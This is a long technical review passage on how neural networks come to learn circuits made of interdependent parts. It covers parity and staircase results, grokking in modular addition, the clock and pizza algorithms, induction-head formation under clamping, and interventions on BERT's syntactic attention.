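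This growth needs a signal in the gradient, which can exist even when an incomplete solution earns nothing. For example, suppose a single neuron adds up all the bits, each +1 or −1, and is active when the sum is positive. Apart from its sign, the gradient on the weight of xᵢ is the average of label × xᵢ, counting zero whenever the neuron is inactive. Suppose the label is a product of four bits. If xᵢ is one of them, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a product of three bits. If xᵢ is irrelevant, the result is a product of five bits. Whether the neuron is active depends on whether most bits are +1, which is weakly correlated with a product of three bits and even more weakly with a product of five, so the gradient is larger in magnitude for the relevant bits.

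For n = 51, the gradient is about 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. A single example adds noise of about 0.7, so the larger gradient is detectable only after averaging over roughly 400,000 examples. There are about 250,000 possible sets of four bits, which is a similar number.

A rule that ignores a relevant bit gets no reward, but a network with random starting weights uses every bit. Its output depends very slightly on the product of the relevant bits, and gradient descent can strengthen that dependence.

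To make the signal easy to follow, Barak and colleagues designed a network that divides the input into k blocks with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. The average gradient on a relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks, as in the product example, while the average gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero. They proved that, without noise and for k of 3 or more, this network's error rate is at least 49% for almost all of its training time.

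The proof for ordinary two-layer networks is more limited. It requires an even k, starting weights of a special form, and batches of about nᵏ examples, which are so large that a single step reveals the relevant bits. The proof does not explain why training also succeeds with small batches in experiments.

Parity therefore shows that the amount of training gradient descent needs to build interdependent parts can grow so fast with the number of parts that a large circuit of this kind would never form in practice. It does not show that gradient descent is unable to build such parts.

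### Staircases and leaps

The cost falls sharply if the target also rewards smaller combinations of the same bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare x₁x₂x₃ with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both depend on the same three bits. The table gives the lowest average squared error that a learner can reach with different sets of bits:

| Bits the learner uses | Error on x₁x₂x₃ | Error on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
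|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

For the sum, x₁ is useful immediately, x₂ becomes useful once the learner has x₁, and x₃ becomes useful once it has both. Without x₁, the other two bits are useless, even together. Ablating the finished solution would show this strong dependence on x₁, even though the solution is easy to learn one bit at a time.

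The gradients differ in the same way. At the start of training, each weight in a network with n inputs is typically about 1/√n. For x₁x₂x₃, the gradient on the weight of x₁ contains the weights of x₂ and x₃, so it is only about 1/n. For the sum, the term x₁ gives that weight a large gradient immediately. Once it has grown, the gradient on the weight of x₂ becomes large, and once both weights have grown, so does the gradient on the weight of x₃.

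Abbe and colleagues studied which targets very wide two-layer networks can learn from a number of examples proportional to n. A target can be learned this way only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. This condition, the *merged-staircase property*, is also sufficient except for some special choices of coefficients.

The terms do not have to form a single chain. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies because each bit also has its own term, so a network is rewarded for learning each bit before it learns the product. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not qualify, because its last term introduces both x₃ and x₄ at once.

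For targets without this property, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the *leap*. For any ordering of the terms, find the largest number of new variables that a single term adds. The leap is the smallest value this number can take over all orderings. They conjecture that a target with leap L takes about n^(L−1) training steps, or about n steps if L is 1, with a new example at each step. Here is what this implies for n = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

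| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion |

The amount of training needed depends on the largest leap and hardly at all on the total number of variables. Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ to the six-bit product reduces the training needed by a factor of about a million, because the network can reuse the variables it has already learned. Methods that use a fixed set of features need on the order of n⁶ examples with or without the added term.

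Their experiments are consistent with this. One target function depended on 14 of 100 input bits, through terms that added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The loss fell in steps separated by plateaus as the network learned each group in turn. For another target, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 inputs, the network learned all three relevant bits in fewer than 5,000 steps without a plateau. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out that the network had to learn several parts in order.

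The formula is still a conjecture. The proof covers two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a particular family of targets. It also assumes that the first layer is trained before the second and that the size of the weights is limited, unlike in ordinary training.

### Gates that predict the final label

The leap describes which inputs a target depends on, whereas a circuit also has intermediate results. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, studied targets computed by a tree of two-input logic gates. Their network had the same tree shape, with a small trainable network in place of each gate. They trained it one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the inputs, and used the final label as the training signal for every layer.

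Success depended on whether each gate's output correlated with the final label. Suppose a gate tends to output +1 when the label is +1. Training then raises the output of the corresponding small network on input pairs where the gate gives +1 and lowers it where the gate gives −1, so the small network learns to copy the gate. If the gate's output is uncorrelated with the label, training pushes the small network towards the same output on all four input pairs, and the later layers lose the information they need.

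Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, when the input bits are independent, this method recovers the whole function if every gate that matters has a large enough correlation with the label. They also showed that every such tree of AND and OR gates, with or without negated outputs, has an input distribution that meets a similar condition. An AND gate is easier to learn than a parity gate because one input can be informative by itself. If that input is off, the output is off. One input of a parity gate gives no information about the output when the bits are fair and independent.

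A small change in the data can make parity learnable too. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained two-layer networks to compute the parity of 5 bits among 128. Training failed completely when each bit was equally likely to be +1 or -1, but reached perfect accuracy when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6.

The bias gives partial solutions some credit. Each bit now averages 0.2, so for a relevant bit x₁, the average of label × x₁ is the product of the averages of the other four relevant bits, or 0.0016. Multiplying the label by two relevant bits raises the average to 0.008. The average is 0.04 with three, 0.2 with four and 1 with all five, while each irrelevant bit in the product divides it by five. With fair bits, the average is zero until all five relevant bits are included.

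The failure with fair bits is consistent with the successes of Barak and colleagues. Their largest main task had 27,405 possible answers, while this task has about 265 million, so a network might need far more training to solve it.

Correlation at every gate is also less necessary when all layers train together. Barak and colleagues found that a deeper network could learn a parity almost perfectly this way, but did no better than chance when trained one layer at a time. The early layers had no useful target of their own, but they could still improve together with the later ones.

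### Parities with the intermediate answers included

Another way to give partial credit is to ask for the intermediate results. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a "ladder" version of parity. For four bits, the network must output the parity of the first two, the parity of the last two, and the parity of all four. For 16 bits, the pairs combine into groups of four, then eight, then sixteen. If these outputs were terms of one sum, the leap would be 2, compared with 16 for the final parity alone.

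A commenter reports that ordinary training works on such tasks in practice. In the 16-bit experiments, the network first learned the 4-bit and 8-bit parities in early layers and then combined them. But in the 8-bit case, some of the 8-bit parity already appeared in the first layer, so a network can apparently skip some of the intermediate steps its designer had in mind. The comment describes unfinished work and gives no measurements, so it is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

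In the ladder task, the pieces earn credit by design, but with natural data, researchers have to measure whether they do. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz made a first attempt with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training a network that saw only a single patch of 3 × 3 pixels from each image. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Even a tiny part of a photograph therefore gives some information about the label, although this does not show that every intermediate feature of an image classifier is informative.

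Whether part of the induction circuit is useful without the rest depends on the training text. A previous-token head can improve predictions on its own in English, but not in the repeated random sequences that Nanda and colleagues used. To find out how hard a circuit was to learn, researchers have to check whether the training data contain examples that an incomplete version helps predict.

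## Small models examined throughout training

Researchers can work out the complete algorithm a small network uses and then trace it back through the training checkpoints. The best-known example is Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition, which is in the same paper as the three conjectures about the induction circuit.

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock face, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30%) and tested it on the rest. They used all the training pairs at every step, and a version of Adam with weight decay.

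The network soon got every training pair right but still did poorly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

### Addition by rotation

The trained network adds numbers by treating them as angles. Modulo 12, one full turn has 12 steps of 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network would add them as follows:

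1. The embedding, a table with one vector per input token, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. These are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.
2. The attention heads and the neurons after them multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. The cosine is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1. This is an angle of 90°, which stands for 3.
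3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer. Each answer's score is the cosine of the difference.

The wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, close to the 1 that the right answer gets. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several *frequencies* and adds up the scores. At frequency 5, for example, each step is 150° instead of 30°:

| Answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
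|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| **3** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks trained from different random starts used the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies that varied between networks.

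### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures, which they computed throughout training:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the outputs keep only the terms that the algorithm uses at the key frequencies. It falls when the circuit can add on its own.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the outputs. It rises when the network depends on the circuit for answers that it previously got by memorising.

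They divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Memorisation was complete by about step 1,400 in all five networks, but the lengths of the other two phases varied.

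The circuit grew gradually in the weights for thousands of steps before test performance jumped. During that time, memorised answers were still adding noise to the outputs on unseen pairs, and test accuracy rose as weight decay removed those answers.

The training loss hardly changed while the circuit formed, so it probably provided little of the pressure to build the circuit. The sum of squared weights did fall, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drove the change. A network that relies more on the circuit can keep its training loss low with smaller weights, so even a half-built circuit was useful, a benefit that the intricacy argument does not account for.

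Both measures are computed from the network's outputs, so they detect the circuit only once its steps work together to some extent. They can't show whether the embedding or the output weights took shape first. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that, across studies of modular addition, the last layer usually becomes visibly organised before the embedding settles.

### What the delay depends on

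Without weight decay, the network never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit did not form at all. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that networks trained without regularisation run into rounding errors in the final softmax. When they prevented these errors, networks grokked without regularisation. The failed run without weight decay may therefore have stalled because of rounding errors, so it does not prove that the circuit needs weight decay to form.

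The amount of training data also affected when the network generalised. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, it had not generalised after 40,000 steps. It generalised late with 30% to 50%, and immediately with 60% or more. Even when it generalised immediately, it learned the Fourier algorithm. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) similarly found that networks learned the same kind of Fourier features whether they generalised late or improved steadily. This circuit can therefore form without a long delay.

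### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn more than one algorithm for this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. A transformer with its attention fixed to weight both numbers equally learned a different one, which they call the *pizza*.

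The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Modulo 12, the average of 8 and 7 lies at 225°, and the average of 1 and 2 at 45°. Both pairs add up to 3, and both averages lie on the same line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication.

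The algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The average of 4 and 10 is the centre, which lies on every line. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer and *w* is the angle of one step. The extra factor is 0.97 for 8 + 7 and zero for 4 + 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several frequencies, which fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the network got 32.8% of the pairs right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

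As networks were allowed to use less of their learned attention, they switched sharply from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm, and wider networks switched after a smaller reduction. Many networks used neither algorithm in its usual form. Among networks with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer met a strict test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones did.

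Some of this disagreement comes from describing the networks at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the network finds the answer by combining groups with different intervals. On this view, two networks can share an algorithm while carrying out its steps differently.

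### How a progress measure can miss an algorithm

Restricted loss was designed for the clock. On a pizza network, it would discard the variation that depends on *a* − *b* and keep the rest. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that clock terms alone explain 81% of the variance in an artificial pizza's outputs, and that pizza terms explain the same share of a clock's. Restricted loss would therefore probably fall as a pizza formed, and a researcher could mistake this for a clock forming.

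A better test is whether adding pizza terms to the clock terms improves the fit. Adding them raises the explained variance by 0.19 for an artificial example of the pizza algorithm, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, so those networks did not use that algorithm.

A progress measure can also miss a temporary mechanism, because researchers choose the key frequencies from the finished network. Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles in a pizza network had a companion at another frequency, which worked best on the input pairs where the main circle failed. In the finished network, the main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, while the companions alone reached 16.7%. They conjecture that the companions formed early to compensate for the main circles' failures, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. If so, a restricted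 loss based on the final frequencies would leave out a mechanism that helped the network add when it was half-trained.

### Competition between frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked all 11 possible frequencies from the start of training in two-layer networks without attention that add modulo 23. By the end of training, each of the 512 neurons had specialised in one frequency. Its incoming and outgoing weights both formed waves at that frequency, and the outgoing phase was twice the incoming one.

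A neuron is useful only if these two waves match, but at the start every neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. He et al. show that, when the starting weights are small, each frequency grows separately from the others. Training shifts the phases towards a match while it changes the size of the waves. A frequency that starts larger and closer to a match grows faster, so it usually comes to dominate the neuron. This supports the conjecture that training strengthens partial circuits already present at initialisation. The proof covers early training, for neurons that square their input.

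They also describe grokking differently. They trained on 75% of the pairs with stronger weight decay and still found a delay before the network generalised. While the network memorised the training pairs, all the frequencies in each neuron were already growing at different rates. The total size of the weights then kept growing through the first part of generalisation, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network the squared weights fell while the circuit formed. The set-ups differ in several ways, so neither result refutes the other, but the three phases and their causes may differ between networks that grok.

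### Five-digit addition

In the experiments above, a single ability improves abruptly. When a network learns several abilities, its average loss can hide some of the sudden improvements. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. They plotted the loss separately for each of the answer's six tokens.

Each token's loss had its own sharp drop, and most of these drops were visible as small bumps in the average loss. The second token's drop, around step 270, was not visible there because it overlapped with the end of the first token's drop, which had begun around step 150. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a later, consistent finding by Quirke and Barez that transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one per digit, and use different algorithms for different positions.

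A language model's loss averages over far more than six abilities, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that each of the model's circuits forms smoothly.

### From token counts to induction

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to language. Each training sequence came from a different *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The sequences had 100 tokens, usually drawn from a vocabulary of two or three. To predict well, a model has to estimate each new chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

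Take this short sequence:

A A A A A A A B B B

A model could estimate the probability that the next token is B in three ways:

| Strategy | What it uses | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 50% |
| Unigram | How often each token has occurred | 30% |
| Bigram | What has followed B so far | 75% |

The bigram strategy is best. B has followed B both times, but the estimate is 75% rather than 100% because there are so few examples. Two-layer, attention-only transformers started with uniform predictions, which quickly came to resemble the unigram strategy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again and the predictions switched to the bigram strategy.

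The final mechanism is a version of the induction circuit in which the second layer attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. One-layer transformers never got past the unigram strategy, even when trained eight times longer. When the next token depended on the previous two, a larger model went through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages.

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with one set of weights for each layer. Its first layer started by weighting all earlier positions equally, which was enough for the gradient to start training the second layer to match tokens correctly. The first layer's gradient initially favoured the current token, and it came to favour the previous token only after the second layer had begun to improve.

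In this model, the later part of the circuit therefore starts to form first, using a crude version of the earlier part. This is similar to what Nanda and colleagues suggested about a head that spreads its attention evenly. The evidence for this order was less clear in the full transformers.

The simplified model also predicted that the first layer would temporarily put extra weight on tokens three, five and seven places back during training, even though only the token one place back is useful. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in real transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss.

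### Whether the simpler solution causes a delay

In the staircase tasks, learning a simple part of the target made the rest easier to learn. Edelman and colleagues suspect that learning the unigram strategy instead makes the bigram strategy harder to learn. They trained transformers on chains where token frequencies carried almost no information, so the unigram strategy was nearly useless. These models learned the bigram strategy much faster and without a long plateau, and this held even when they were tested on the original kind of chain.

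Their analysis of the simplified model suggests a reason. With the original chains, the first gradient step strongly favours the current token in the first layer, which pushes the model towards the unigram strategy. This strong bias disappears when the unigram strategy is useless.

However, the experiment does not isolate this effect. The two-token chains ranged from ones where the unigram strategy was useless to ones where it was nearly optimal. When it was useless, the probability of a given next token differed by about 50 percentage points, on average, depending on the current token. When it was nearly optimal, the difference was about 10 points, compared with 33 in the original chains. The models that learned fastest therefore also had the strongest bigram signal. Edelman and colleagues accordingly say only that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one.

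### How far the results carry

Very different kinds of networks learn Fourier features for modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found them in networks that read their input one token at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them, along with grokking, in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But the networks may share these features because of the task, since adding modulo *n* is equivalent to rotating a circle. Most of what a language model learns has no such exact structure.

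The gap between training and test performance depends on the model having a small, fixed set of examples to memorise. Models trained on five-digit addition and the repeated-subsequence task showed no gap when every example was new, although their loss still fell in sharp drops. The gap appeared when Nanda and colleagues limited the addition task to 700 examples and the subsequence task to 512. The sharp drops are therefore more likely than the delayed generalisation to occur in models that rarely see the same text twice.

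The methods are also hard to apply to other networks and tasks. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and their progress measures apply only to its task. The measures show that a circuit is growing but don't predict when test performance will jump.

The Markov-chain task resembles language modelling more closely, but it has a tiny vocabulary, and a single circuit accounts for almost all of the possible improvement. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the study by Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data and did not test how well the models perform on a different distribution of chains. A model trained on ordinary text can reduce its loss by learning many simple patterns at the same time, and a pattern that delays one circuit could help another form.

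## Experiments that supply, block or count the parts

Checkpoints show the order in which the parts of a circuit appear, but an earlier part need not have caused a later one. To test whether it did, researchers can supply a part from the start of training, prevent one from forming, or change when the model sees the examples where that part is useful.

### Supplying parts of the induction circuit

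In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used small transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each training sequence contained two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the label that had followed that character. With characters A and B and labels 0 and 1, a sequence might be:

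A 0 B 1 A

The answer here is 0. There were 50 characters and five labels. Their pairings changed at random between sequences, so the model could find the answer only in the sequence itself.

The model first learned to give equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy levelled off at 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. Then the loss fell suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

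Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five computations:

1. The previous-token head attends to the preceding token.
2. It copies that token's identity across.
3. The induction head learns where in the residual stream to read its queries, keys and values.
4. It matches the query from the final A to the key of the 0.
5. It copies the label 0 to the output.

They then trained new models with some of these computations *clamped*, meaning that the program overwrote the chosen activations with perfect values at every training step while the rest of the network learned as usual. For example, they supplied the first computation by fixing one head's attention entirely on the previous token.

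The product example from earlier shows what to expect. Suppose a circuit has three parts that start at 0.01, and the program holds some of them at their final value of 1:

| Parts supplied | Time until the output reaches half its target |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| One | 4.6 |
| Two | 0.7 |

If two parts are supplied, the remaining part *a* changes at the rate da/dt = 1 − a. It grows fastest at the very start, so the loss falls exponentially and there is no plateau. A plateau that survives a clamp suggests that at least two of the remaining parts are still waiting for each other. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for sets of clamps that removed the plateau, in a model with only one active head in the second layer:

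| Computations supplied | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token (1) | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head (1 and 2) | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (5 and the values in 3) | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Close to an exponential curve |
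| Everything needed to find the right label (1, 2, 4 and the queries and keys in 3) | Smooth exponential curve |

"What needs to go right for an induction head?" concluded that the sudden drop in loss comes from three interacting subcircuits: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier accounts usually mentioned only the first two. Each subcircuit could improve from the first training step if the other two were already in place, so none was too complex to learn by itself.

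Changing the data gave further evidence that matching and copying are separate. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the complete circuit.

The clamps show that the parts depend on each other, but they supply finished parts, whereas ordinary training has only rough ones. Normally, the previous-token head's output is added to the token's own vector, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. Clamping the whole head kept them apart, so some of the speed-up may come from that separation rather than from the head itself. This caveat matters because supplying the attention pattern alone made so little difference.

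Supplying too much of one part can do harm. When the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower. In an ordinary trained model, only three of the eight did this. Ablating the other five reduced accuracy to 34%, even though the researchers kept the second layer's attention unchanged, so those five heads were apparently helping with copying.

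A progress measure would have separated the subcircuits less clearly. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave the induction head perfect attention at each one, and measured the loss. The resulting curve for copying still had a plateau, although copying is quick to learn when matching works from the start. The product example shows why. At time 90, each of the three parts has reached only 0.10, because each grows slowly until the others have grown. Testing one part with perfect versions of the other two measures how much it has grown by that point, but not how quickly it could have grown if the other two had been perfect throughout training.

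The experiments also show why it is hard to tell which heads a circuit needs. After training, ablating any second-layer head except the strongest made almost no difference, and the strongest head alone reached 98%. Any of the eight heads could learn the task as the only active head in its layer, though the drop came later, so the extra heads sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

The strongest head also learned fastest when trained alone, which fits the idea that weak circuits present at initialisation compete to develop first. But the second head to form in the full model was among the slower ones when trained alone, so initial advantages did not fully determine the order in which the heads formed.

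### Blocking attention between related words

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested a stage in a larger model's training by preventing it. They trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one might link verbs to their objects and another nouns to their adjectives. The researchers call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*.

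They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. One pair contains "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

In ordinary training, syntactic attention rose abruptly, and the BLiMP score rose abruptly soon afterwards. To test whether one change led to the other, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that depended on the strongest attention between each pair of grammatically linked words. With a positive coefficient the term penalised such attention, and with a negative one it rewarded it. Here are the averages over three runs after 100,000 steps:

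| Attention between linked words | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Models penalised throughout training showed no clear jump in either syntactic attention or grammatical ability. This is good evidence that the jump in grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention or something closely tied to it. However, these models still scored well above chance, so some grammatical ability does not require the syntactic attention stage. They apparently handled some of the sentences another way.

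Although syntactic attention is a necessary part, rewarding it did not improve the final BLiMP score and made the model worse at predicting hidden words.

The brief penalty shows that the models did not need syntactic attention in the first 3,000 steps. Once the penalty ended, syntactic attention rose sooner and further than in ordinary training. The models also had a slightly lower loss, although this advantage faded with longer training.

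At around 6,000 steps, penalised models began to improve through some other strategy. A penalty that ended earlier could delay the usual jump in syntactic attention, but if the penalty continued past that point, the jump never came, even after the penalty was removed. Models did worst when the penalty ended while they were changing strategy.

The timing is some of the strongest evidence for a causal link. When changes to the penalty shifted the jump in syntactic attention, grammatical ability still rose after the jump. Comparing finished models would not have revealed this link, because the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the BLiMP score across 25 BERT models trained from different random starts.

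The penalty may have affected more than grammar, because grammatically linked words are often close together. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty encouraged the model to treat a passage more like an unordered collection of words. They also accept that the cause might be a pattern closely related to syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself.

A stage can also matter during training and then stop mattering. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Ranadive and others (2023) in which networks needed selective neurons only early in training. Ablating those neurons after training could not show that they had once been necessary.

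### Changing the examples at different times

Another way to intervene is to change how much a circuit lowers the training loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to tokens that call for induction, only during a short window of training. All the models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so any difference between them came from the timing of the window.

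Extra weight early in training delayed induction heads or prevented them from forming. In a middle window it had little effect. In later windows, such as steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500, it made induction heads form sooner.

This result differs from the product example, where a stronger reward shortens the plateau whenever it is applied. The early harm suggests that something else has to happen before the model can benefit from more induction examples. Perhaps the extra weight initially strengthens a simpler strategy that interferes, as Edelman and colleagues suspected of token counting in their Markov-chain task. The experiment shows that timing matters but does not identify the earlier stage.

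Researchers can also stop rewarding a circuit during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trains a model on natural text but masks the loss on tokens that induction could predict correctly. Unlike a penalty on attention, this lets the attention heads do anything that helps predict the remaining tokens. Any ability that still develops does not require training on copying.

Adding different tasks may supply missing parts. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that models had shorter plateaus when they trained on several kinds of in-context task in parallel instead of one. The models may have reused a part learned for one task in another, although the mixture could also have made training easier in other ways.

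### Counting the missing parts

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) makes the strongest experimental case against partial credit, though it is a preprint by a single independent researcher with no sign of peer review. Dong argues that in the slowest step of forming a circuit, the last missing parts have to form together, and a model that gets all but one of them right gains nothing.

The main test used small transformers and a parity task, in which no incomplete set of the relevant bits predicts the answer. Each relevant bit counted as one part. Dong first trained the models on shorter parities, adding one bit at a time, until they had the desired number of parts. Dong then trained them on the full task, mixing in some questions from the earlier task so that they would keep the parts they had.

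If only the missing parts matter, a large circuit that is nearly finished should take no longer than a small one with the same number of parts to go. With three parts missing, the median waits were:

| Parts in the full circuit | Parts already built | Steps until the circuit formed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 |

Circuits formed much faster when Dong supplied their parts in advance. The two larger circuits then took only 1.37 and 1.19 times as long to form as the smallest, whereas with no parts supplied the time increased about thirteenfold over the range of circuit sizes tested.

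The estimates are rough because each comes from only 8 to 16 runs. Every 95% interval included the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the true waits could differ considerably. The waits agreed less closely when fewer parts were missing, and these still differed by a factor of up to 1.86 after Dong corrected for two problems with the questions used to maintain the earlier parts.

This experiment shows how long training takes when there is no partial credit, and that a model can assemble a five-part circuit in stages if the training data reward each stage. It cannot show whether circuits in language models earn partial credit, because the task was designed to rule it out.

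### A shortcut that changed the count

Dong withdrew some results from another task because the models had solved it with fewer parts than intended. At certain positions, the next token was the sum of the previous *K* tokens, modulo 64. With K = 3, a sequence could continue like this:

5 2 4 11 17

Here 11 = 5 + 2 + 4 and 17 = 2 + 4 + 11, but 17 is also 2 × 11 − 5. When one sum directly follows another, it equals twice the previous sum minus the token *K* + 1 places back. A model can therefore predict the second sum from two tokens, however large *K* is.

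To find out which method the models used, Dong tested them on sums that did not follow another sum, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table compares accuracy on those sums with accuracy where the shortcut works:

| Intended parts | Steps until the ability formed | Accuracy without the shortcut, relative to accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1,738 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 0.03 |
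| 5 | 938 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 962 | 0.03 |

Only the models with K = 2 had learned the real sum, so Dong withdrew the claim that the results for three or more parts measured how hard each part is to learn. The parity task avoids this shortcut because successive answers are independent. How intricate a circuit appears can depend on how a researcher assumes the model must solve the task.

In these models, Dong also found that different runs took almost the same time in the easiest settings. In the hardest, the waits were close to *memoryless*. After an initial delay, a model that had already waited a long time was hardly more likely to succeed in the next few steps than one that had not. The wait also fell roughly in proportion to the number of attention heads. Both results suggest that the circuit formed by a lucky coincidence, but they come from models that were supposed to learn three parts and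 used the shortcut instead.

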